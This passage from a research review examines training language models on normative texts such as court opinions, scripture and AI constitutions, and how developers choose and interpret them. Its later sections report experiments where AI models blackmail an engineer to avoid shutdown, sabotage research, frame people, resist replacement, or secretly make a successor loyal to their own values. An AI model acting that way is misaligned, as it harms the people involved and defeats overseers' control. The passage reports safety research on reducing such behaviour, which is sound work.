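| Exclude the old opinions | 0 and 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Halve their weight | 150 and 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Attach dates | 300 and 100 | 75% | 0% |

Real opinions contain clues to their age, so a real model would do somewhat better than this without any labels.

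Excluding the old opinions gives the right answer here but leaves the model with no knowledge of the old rule. Someone must also decide which texts are outdated, which is fairly easy for an overruled case but much harder for a scripture that millions of people still follow. Giving the old opinions less weight keeps some knowledge of the old rule, but the developer would have to cut them to a third of their weight just to reach an even split.

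Dating the documents lets developers keep all the text and lets the model learn that the rule changed. But the dates help only if the question has a date too. Without one, the model may answer from any part of its corpus, as Talkie's replies about the year suggest. Post-training would therefore have to teach the model to answer as of today unless the user asks about the past.

Reliable dates are also hard to get. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year its series began, so text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the corpus that was supposed to end in 1913. Kocur found eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, because the library had classified them by the period of the original work. Choosing a date is even harder for scripture, because a recent translation of an ancient text has at least two dates, and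 its wording may reflect the translator's values as well as the author's.

Developers could pair an old text with criticism of it, placed before the text, after it, or both. The position matters because a language model predicts each token only from those before it. If a court opinion begins with a note such as "The Supreme Court later rejected this reasoning", the model can learn that opinions with this label contain abandoned views. If the note comes at the end, the model learns to follow such an argument with a rebuttal.

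Developers split long documents into pieces that fit the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and this can separate a passage from the text that explains it. Henderson and colleagues warn that if a quoted slur or racist law fills most of a 512-token window, the model learns from it as though the judge had written it approvingly. A 20,000-token opinion would span three of TypewriterLM's 8,192-token windows, and a note at the top would appear only in the first unless the developer repeated it.

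Pairing an old text with a later one that responds to it works best for law, where the reversal is official and dated. A verse of scripture can't be repealed, so the developer would have to choose a commentary to pair with it, and commentators disagree about what the verse means.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

The most direct evidence is about selecting text by date, which historical language models test in an extreme form. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, tested a milder version by further training existing models on 593 bestselling novels. They made a separate version of each model for every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The models then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", which don't mention gender.

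The models put women in leadership roles in 8% of answers after training on novels from the 1950s and in 22% after training on those from the 2010s. In between, the figure fell to 4% before rising to 12% in the 1990s. References to same-sex relationships rose from 0% to 10% between the 1980s and the 2000s. The choice of training books can therefore change whom a model depicts in a role, even after modern pretraining. Each figure comes from a small number of prompts with 50 answers apiece, so differences of a few points may be noise.

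Some evidence supports using date labels for facts. Kocur cites a 2022 study by Dhingra and colleagues, who gave a model explicit dates so that users could query facts that go out of date. It is less clear whether the same method works for values, because a fact such as a president's name changes on a known day, while approval of corporal punishment fades over generations. Training on old text without labels doesn't make a model good at telling periods apart. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie was only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did better, as did a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training for the task.

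There is less evidence for the other two remedies. Luo and colleagues did not vary the weights of their sources, although one library supplies nearly all the text. Henderson and colleagues explain why a quotation needs its context, but did not compare models trained with and without that context. A good experiment would train otherwise identical models on the same old opinions, applying a different remedy to each, and ask every model what the law was in 1900, what it is now and why it changed. A model that answered only the question about current law correctly would have lost knowledge of the law's history.

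### Whether newer text is better

Defenders of old texts reply that current web text has biases too. In the answers of models trained on novels, negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues think this probably reflects attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A developer who replaced the novels of the 1990s with those of the 2000s would have improved the portrayal of some groups and worsened that of Muslims. Because newer text does not always reflect better values, it makes more sense to check old and new sources for the same list of biases than to set a cutoff year.

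Old texts also contain arguments for reform. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in his *Plessy* dissent that the Constitution is colour-blind. Frederick Douglass attacked the *Dred Scott* ruling in a speech within months of the decision. In 1867 John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons to give women the vote on the same terms as men. A rule that excluded everything written before 1950 would remove these arguments along with the views they opposed, and would train a model to represent those views as unopposed in their time.

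This is a good argument against excluding texts because they are old, but a weaker one for including them in their natural proportions. Harlan was outvoted seven to one, and Mill lost by 196 votes to 73. A model that learns from frequency will mostly learn the majority's view, so a developer who values the reformers would have to find their writing and give it extra weight. Choosing which writers to favor means judging the past by present values, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that old texts could supply those values.

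## Disagreement over what a normative text means

Even if a developer picks good normative texts and corrects for their age, people who accept the same text often disagree about what it requires. Someone has to decide what its words mean in each new case, and careful readers can decide differently. Training a model on the text therefore leaves part of the choice of values to the interpreter, which may be a commentator in the corpus, a paid annotator or the model itself. This is a serious objection for a developer who chose the text to avoid imposing values.

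### Two disputed rules

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Supreme Court considered whether a child could testify about alleged abuse by closed-circuit television from another room, without seeing the defendant. Five justices allowed it. They took the clause's purpose to be reliable evidence, and noted that the defendant's lawyer could still cross-examine the child. The other four relied on the original meaning. They thought being confronted with a witness meant meeting face to face, and that a court could not replace that procedure with another that served the same end.

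Islamic law has a similar dispute about a single word. A verse of the Qur'an (5:6) lists "touching women" among the things after which a man must purify himself before prayer. The Shafi'i school takes the word literally, so a man must wash again after skin contact with a woman he could marry. The Hanafi school takes it as a euphemism for intercourse, so he need not wash again after a handshake. The Maliki school requires washing only if the touch involved desire.

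A model that had seen only the amendment or the verse could recite it but would have no basis for choosing between the readings. A model trained on a real corpus picks up a reading from other text about the rule. If Shafi'i commentaries outnumber Hanafi ones ten to one, a model that matches its corpus will usually advise washing again, even if the developer's only deliberate decision was to include the Qur'an.

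### Where interpretation enters Constitutional AI

In pretraining, this choice of reading is hard to see. It is easier to locate in Constitutional AI, a post-training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe these steps:

1. Researchers give an assistant a request designed to produce a harmful answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
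2. The assistant criticises its answer according to one of the principles. Here it points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to fix the problem, and now advises against hacking. Steps 2 and 3 run four times per request, each time with a randomly chosen principle.
4. The researchers train a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
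5. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model judges which of them better fits a randomly chosen principle.
6. These judgements train a scoring model, whose scores then serve as rewards in further training. The scoring model also learns from people's judgements of which answers are helpful.

A model interprets the principles whenever it criticises, rewrites or compares answers. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the comparisons and used them to obtain 182,831 judgements, about 11,400 per principle. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. People have very different ideas of such a person, and the judging model has to supply one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the later steps as distilling a language model's "interpretations of a set of principles".

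Crowdworkers found the method's final models significantly less harmful than models trained on human feedback. But the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases telling users that they were valued. Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which means they judged the model's interpretation by a standard that the original principles didn't contain.

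### Why the remedy is partly circular

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how well a single broad principle works in training. They trained a 175-billion-parameter model with instructions that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". It was nearly as harmless as a model trained with a longer list of principles, and expressed much less desire for power or survival.

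The researchers also call it a "potentially huge problem" that this approach leaves AI systems to interpret the principle. They expect the interpretation to vary with culture, language and era, and presume that the pretraining data determine it in some complex way. One of their examples shows how much a model can read into a broad principle. When asked whether it would say that "we" should welcome immigrants, the model declined to take a position on the grounds that people should decide such questions. That is a defensible view of what is best for humanity, but one could also defend the view that an assistant should argue for humane treatment of refugees.

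If Kundu and colleagues are right about pretraining, a developer who uses principles to correct a biased corpus relies on that same corpus to interpret the principles. Suppose a web crawl contains little writing by a minority group and a lot of hostile writing about that group. The developer adds a principle that answers must respect everyone's dignity. The model learns what insults the group from the same crawl, so it may overlook insults that appear there as normal speech. Filtering a corpus with an AI constitution, as Young proposes, has the same weakness.

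This circularity is only partial, though. A corpus usually contains criticism of its own prejudices, and Bai and colleagues' results show that a model can recognise and write better answers than the ones it first produces. A principle can therefore bring out the better part of what a model has learned. But it can't supply knowledge that the corpus lacks, such as how members of a minority would react to a phrase if they wrote almost none of the text.

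### Measuring disagreement

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how much interpretations vary. It opens with an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later released them under the same law, reasoning that confinement had become the greater harm.

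For the main study, the researchers turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into 56 rules, such as "minimise overall threats to humanity". They asked five open models from three companies whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations, and for two of the rules, on more than 85%. These rates are high, given that five models answering at random would disagree on 94%, but a single model that was much stricter than the other four could also produce them.

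All five models usually favored broad readings over narrow ones, but how strongly varied by model and rule. He and colleagues conclude that the same constitution could produce quite different assistants if developers started from different models. This fits Kundu and colleagues' suspicion about pretraining, but all five models had also been post-trained, which could explain some of the differences.

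The researchers also simulated twelve interpreters by giving one model twelve different sets of instructions. One set tells the model to read the rule narrowly, much as some judges keep to a law's wording. Another tells it to read broadly and serve the rule's purpose. The other ten adapt more specific conventions that courts use to interpret statutes. The measure of disagreement is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

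where p is the share of interpreters giving each verdict. Suppose nine of the twelve say that an answer complies and three say that it doesn't. Twelve interpreters form 66 pairs, and 9 × 3 = 27 of those pairs disagree. The entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits.

| Split | Disagreeing pairs, out of 66 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 1 | 11 | 0.41 |
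| 9 to 3 | 27 | 0.81 |
| 8 to 4 | 32 | 0.92 |
| 6 to 6 | 36 | 1.00 |

Entropy rises quickly with the first few dissenters and then levels off. He et al. selected conversations as hard cases if their entropy was at least 0.9 bits, which means a split of 8 to 4 or closer.

### Rewriting rules and constraining interpreters

One remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature might amend an unclear law. He and colleagues took the five rules on which the twelve interpreters disagreed most and had a small model propose new wordings. They kept the wordings that reduced disagreement on the hard cases, then tested them on 5,000 other conversations. The table gives the rules in shortened form.

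| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
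| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Rewording the rules reduced the entropy of interpreters' judgments by 72% to 95%, and most of the seven people who compared these versions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But three of the rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. In one, a duty to oppose practices such as slavery and torture becomes a ban on promoting them. An answer about spreadsheets does neither, so interpreters could disagree about whether it meets the original rule but would nearly all agree that it meets the new one. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about whether a rule applied to the conversation, rather than about values. The new rule is also weaker, since a model that stayed neutral while a user praised torture would arguably comply. He and colleagues acknowledge that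 interpreters can agree on a reading that the rule's author didn't intend.

The other remedy is to keep the rule and constrain how the models interpret it. The researchers gave all five models in the panel the same interpretive instructions, one of the twelve sets at a time, and tested them on the five rules that had divided the panel most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions. Many of the sets reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

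This usefully makes a model's behaviour more predictable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone still has to choose the instructions. In *Craig*, telling all nine justices to follow the clause's purpose would have produced agreement by adopting the majority's side.

### Adding decided cases

Courts also limit interpretation by following earlier decisions. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), a legal researcher at Oxford compares AI models to judges and argues that developers should combine principles with decided cases. A principle such as "respect privacy" leaves a lot open, but each decision shows how it applies to particular facts, and a series of them gradually makes its meaning more specific. Caputo draws on a University of Washington project, funded by OpenAI, in which experts evaluate cases for models to follow. (Caputo has since begun working with that team.)

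Suppose experts have decided under the privacy principle that a model may look up a plumber's business address but not the new home address of a user's former partner. Both decisions fit a rule based on whether the person has made the address public, and they also fit a rule based on the risk of harassment. If another user, who was adopted as a baby, wants to find their birth mother's address, the model should refuse under the first rule but could perhaps help under the second.

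Caputo recognises that precedents can support several rules equally well, and that judges then turn to considerations such as justice and policy. Decided cases therefore settle some questions but not all. Members of the public can also read a decision and its reasons and object to either, which is much harder to do with 182,831 unexplained judgements by a model. But the choice of experts then matters as much as the choice of principles did.

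Caputo also discusses who should do the judging. A single model would probably apply a principle more consistently than a group of people, who have different backgrounds and get tired. But the group might reflect more of the ways the public understands the principle.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learns from people's moral judgements instead of written principles. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans recruited online. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On new examples, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. These scores measure how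 well each system predicts the workers' judgements, not whether those judgements were right.

When the institute put Delphi online in 2021, visitors quickly got it to produce racist and sexist judgements, and the website had a disclaimer within days, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi was also inconsistent. It judged it acceptable to spend 15 million dollars on one's children's Christmas presents.

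Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that greater accuracy would not fix the underlying problem with Delphi, a system that answers moral questions. Its developers called it a description of people's moral views, but an answer such as "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user. A description can include conflicting views, while giving a single answer favours some of them. Averaging many people's guesses works for the weight of an ox because anyone can check the result, but moral answers can't be checked that way, and the majority can be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in parts of Europe.

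*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of their criticism, gives an example of how labelling can hide disagreement. Three workers assessed whether each of a model's moral judgements was plausible, and the majority opinion became the correct label, so a two-to-one vote looked the same in the data as a unanimous one.

Talat and colleagues also object that nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. Moral views change through debate, and a system that turns past opinions into verdicts gives dissenters no way to take part, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

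The developers defend Delphi by saying that it predicts the judgements of particular people, and that they published the data without endorsing it. Jiang and colleagues add that starting from many people's judgements reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. They trace this approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that patterns in people's judgements of particular cases could reveal their moral principles. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers share prejudices and want to combine Delphi with such principles. An earlier paper from the team, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), presents Delphi as an improvement on AI systems that do not account for human values.

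This defence works for Delphi as a research tool but is less convincing for the answers it gives. A system meant to describe opinion could report that 60% of American respondents considered an action wrong, instead of answering "it's wrong". That would show users that people disagreed and whose opinions the answer reflected. The proposal to correct Delphi with principles also brings back the original problem, because someone has to interpret the principles. Talat and colleagues would rather build specific safety measures and leave moral decisions to people. This is harder with a general assistant, since users ask it for moral advice whether or not its developer planned for that.

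### How NADA's builders chose among interpretations

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had to handle disagreement within a single tradition. They built NADA (Normative Alignment Data), an Arabic-English dataset for post-training, from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars in three teams spent about a year questioning existing models. When they found an answer unacceptable, they wrote a better one, edited a model's answer or adapted outside sources. They produced 2,782 example answers and 5,386 pairs of better and worse answers. About a fifth of the example answers are language model outputs that the scholars approved unchanged.

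The scholars' guidelines call for answers to acknowledge legitimate differences of opinion, rather than take a single position on every question, and to distinguish consensus from majority and minority views where useful. An answer should neither present a contested view as universal nor treat all views as equally well supported. On touch and washing, an answer would presumably state which schools hold which positions.

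Reviewers left out the few questions whose answers they could not agree on, typically ones with several plausible interpretations. This made the dataset more consistent, but it also removed examples of the most difficult kind of disagreement, in which experts can't even agree on how to describe the dispute.

To test the dataset, the researchers trained one model on a standard post-training mix and another on the same mix plus NADA's example answers, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples in that stage. The three team leaders then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained with NADA in 51.3% of judgements and the other in 14.4%, and considered the rest ties or joint failures. Adding the pairs of better and worse answers made no statistically significant difference. Scores on standard tests of general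 ability hardly changed.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The judges had led the work on the dataset, and the model trained with NADA wrote more than twice as much per answer (340 words compared with 152). Longer answers tended to win, which could reflect either the added context that the guidelines require or a preference for length. The result also varied with the questions, as the model won 80.0% of judgements on one team's questions but 33.3% on another's.

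The three judges, all scholars who had helped write the guidelines, often reached different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Sencar and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.18 for this comparison. All three judges preferred the NADA model overall, and some of their disagreement may have been about whether to call two answers a tie.

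### Teaching the disagreement

Defenders of normative texts can reply that most applications of a rule are uncontroversial. Courts and commentators write about the hard cases, which makes disagreement look more common than it is. In *Craig*, all nine justices took for granted that the defendant's lawyer had to be able to cross-examine the child. The figures from He and colleagues also give this reply some support. Even on the five rules that most divided the twelve interpreters, average entropy before rewriting was no higher than that of an 11 to 1 split. But those interpreters were one model given different instructions, and people from different traditions would probably disagree more.

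They can also reply that a model can learn the disagreement itself. The dissent in *Craig* explains the opposing interpretation in detail, and works of comparative Islamic law set out what each school holds and why. A developer who included these texts could train a model to attribute each reading to its supporters. This seems a better use of pretraining than hoping the model will infer one correct reading, but it needs testing. Neither He and colleagues nor Sencar and colleagues compared models trained with and without dissents or commentaries.

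Commentaries would not remove the developer's influence. Some schools have published far more than others, so the developer would have to choose how much weight each school gets in the training mixture. The developer would also have to decide which minority views count as legitimate.

Knowing several interpretations is often enough to give advice. For example, an assistant can ask a user which school they follow before answering a question about washing. But it isn't enough when a model has to act. The lift in He and colleagues' example had to open its doors or keep them shut, and an accurate account of both readings of Asimov's law would not have determined which it should do. The developer has to choose an interpretation for decisions like that.

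## Training on normative texts and measuring the effect

After choosing a normative text and an interpretation of it, a developer still has to decide how to train a model on it and how to tell whether the training worked. Most experiments on these questions are from 2026 and use text about AI, such as constitutions and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

### Turning one document into a training set

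Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give an unusually full account of the procedure. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews under a charter. The charter excludes crews that lack the skill for a voyage, then favours whichever crew has had the least work that year, and never mentions price. The steps were:

1. Write the rules down as a short specification, in this case about 160 words.
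2. Have language models write varied documents that take the rules for granted. The researchers combined 36 settings with 68 kinds of document, such as incident reports, logbooks and newspaper articles, and assigned each document one part of the charter. The model that wrote a draft then rewrote it, and another model rejected documents that got a rule wrong or read unnaturally. About 80% passed all the checks.
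3. Choose the dose and the stage. The researchers used between 1 million and 1 billion tokens in midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.
4. Post-train the model to follow instructions and do the task.
5. Test it in situations that differ from the training text, and compare it with a model trained on the same amount of other text.

The charter is so short that it would take more than 200,000 copies to fill one of the team's standard sets of 47.5 million tokens. Training on it directly would be simpler than inventing documents, but a model gains little from a scarce text after about 20 repetitions, and so many copies would mostly teach it the wording. Invented documents can show the rule in use, such as an incident report in which a clerk checks a crew's skill rating before a voyage. The team also discarded documents that copied twelve words in a row from the charter.

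The form of the text matters too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report an Anthropic experiment with documents about the constitution for the company's model, Claude. The researchers rewrote sets of these documents as chats in which a user asks about the model's values. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details than those trained on the chats, although the advantage was small on open-ended questions. The researchers attribute this to models learning most of their facts from documents in pretraining, while chats mainly teach them how to use those facts.

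### Text about AI in pretraining

The largest pretraining experiment tested whether stories and articles about AI affect a model's own choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they removed text about AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

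The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated nearly 3,000 documents about good behaviour in similar situations and nearly 3,000 about bad behaviour. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions.

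| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of an AI behaving well worked much better than removing text about AI. The added documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. This supports the view that a model needs some text about wrongdoing to learn to avoid it.

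The fall from 45% to 9% partly reflects training on thousands of documents about each test situation. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence, because the training included no documents written specifically about those questions. However, they had the same two-choice format and covered similar risks. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, which models of this size couldn't attempt. Each result also comes from a single training run.

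The difference lasted through post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The test was about deception and power-seeking, but the safety data in post-training was mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests. Post-training aimed at the tested problems might have narrowed the gap. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the idea that a model only imitates the AI systems in its corpus.

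Training on the good examples lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 0.47 when they appeared only near the end. Some tests showed larger drops. On easy school science questions, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.74 when the documents appeared throughout.

### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of these documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version had 340 million tokens of the good examples in midtraining, another had the same amount of the bad examples, and a third had neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

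On the original two-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most chat tests, good and bad documents gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. The good documents led to less blackmail, while the bad ones gave better results on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models acted as agents, the three averages didn't differ significantly.

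The researchers suggest that the stories make questions of alignment more noticeable to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. That would explain why the bad examples helped. The result doesn't rule out other training methods, since OpenAI used only one kind of document and added it only in midtraining. But it shows that a large effect on questions close to the training text can disappear in more realistic tests.

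### Constitutions, stories and ethical advice

Anthropic's experiments used more varied text and a more demanding test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably, then taught it to chat. They tested it in a blackmail scenario, in which the model works with a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and discovers that the engineer is having an affair. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

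None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator describing how the AI thought and kept calm. Adding about 12,000 of them to the constitution documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Even so, a model that resorts to blackmail in about one test in five is far from safe, and the researchers present this training as one part of a larger process.

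They also compared ways of training the finished Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Added training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
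| More scenarios of this second kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The training text in the last row looks quite unlike the test, because the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. It achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude's final step in writing each answer was to revise it to fit the relevant section of the constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The constitution was therefore most useful here as a standard for revising the examples.

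The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for avoiding harm. That training encouraged the same behavior as the documents, so it was not a hard test of whether the benefit would last.

### Identical examples, different values

Examples of good behaviour often fit several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents about a constitution can determine which principle a model learns from such examples. They trained two copies of a small base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In one set, the model preferred certain cheeses because they were affordable, and in the other, because they were American. They then trained both copies on identical conversations, with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

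The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had given a reason for the behavior in the examples, which the examples themselves did not specify.

The researchers then used the method on two models with 32 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution about self-preservation that drew partly on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to help the model accept being replaced. Midtraining on documents about the constitution, followed by training on example conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions in agentic tests from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the midtraining, example conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more example conversations, however, the second model did about as well without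 the midtraining.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and checked whether documents and examples did more in combination than their separate effects would predict:

interaction = score with both − score with examples only − score with documents only + score with neither

Suppose a model chooses affordable items 40% of the time with neither the examples nor the documents, 45% with only the examples, 50% with only the documents and 70% with both. The interaction is 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15 percentage points. Across the six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. So the method can work as described, but a developer can't assume it will work on a particular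 model.

### A few contrary examples

Real post-training data is rarely consistent, so Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when a few examples contradict the documents. They trained one version of a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Each version then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice of crew.

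When the two motives called for different crews, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) favouring the opposite motive. The rates fell to 13% and 46%, so these few examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

The task is artificial, and most results come from one training run. But the team saw a milder version of the same problem when it repeated Li and colleagues' work on self-preservation. In one model, making 2% of the example conversations contradict the constitution raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. The rate was 65% without the documents, so they still gave some protection.

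### Early or late

Adding documents near the end of pretraining takes much less compute than training a model again from the start. Tice and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model that had good examples throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had them only in the last 1% of base training and saw about a tenth as many tokens of them.

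In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a greater advantage in starting early. Their method resembles the single narrator that Aydin and colleagues proposed. They had a language model write first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, that each judged a passage against a constitution. They inserted these comments into about a tenth of the documents, both harmful and harmless, and trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model received the comments throughout pretraining, and another received the same comments only in midtraining.

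The model with early comments chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often and scored 14 points higher on hard questions about the constitution. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantages were about 4 and 7 points. However, the midtraining version resisted jailbreaks slightly better.

The researchers also ranked 16 values by the choices each model made in the dilemmas. Models with early comments put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. The statistical support for this difference is weak because each ranking comes from a single training run and depends on the probabilities a model gave to two fixed options, so another run could produce a different order. In the smaller models, early comments did not change the priorities.

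The advantage in the dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared only when the post-training answers came from the same commenting character, not when they were ordinary answers to the same prompts. A developer who trains early could therefore lose much of the benefit if post-training doesn't match. The two studies used different documents and tests, so they don't show conclusively when to start, but late training seems to be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and may not be enough to change its priorities.

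### Why the comparison needs a control text

Extra training can change a model whatever the text is about. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) measured this with two sets of synthetic advice and stories, each about 45 million tokens, basing one on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral values. They trained adapters, which are small add-ons for existing models, on each set.

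The handbook, which should have been neutral, made the models easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse requests. If a model resists 60% of attacks before training, 50% after training on the handbook and 70% after training on the constitution (these numbers are invented), the constitution seems to add 10 points compared with the untrained model, but 20 compared with the handbook. Lowet and Kurzeja used the handbook's effect by subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter. The result improved resistance to attacks spread over several messages by about 30 points, compared with about 15 for the constitution adapter alone.

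A missing control can also make a text seem more effective than it is. If OpenAI had compared the good documents only with no documents, it would have credited them with the improvement in chat tests. Comparison with the bad documents showed that good behaviour in the stories wasn't the cause. The same doubt applies to the result from Kutasov and colleagues, because their baseline skipped training on the stories. Part of the improvement might have come from training on any well-written text about AI.

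A good control therefore needs to match the amount, style and form of the normative documents. Ordinary web text, which Baines and colleagues used, matches only the amount.

### When later training rewards the opposite

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested persistence more severely, by rewarding a model for breaking the rules it had learned. They first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They used synthetic documents, then examples, then rewards for following the constitution.

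Next, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without training on the constitution, its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With that training, the rate reached 60% after 60 steps, and by step 120 it was about the same as the original model's. The rate still reached 65% when the researchers also kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some other prompts. Harmful answers increased about as slowly in a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

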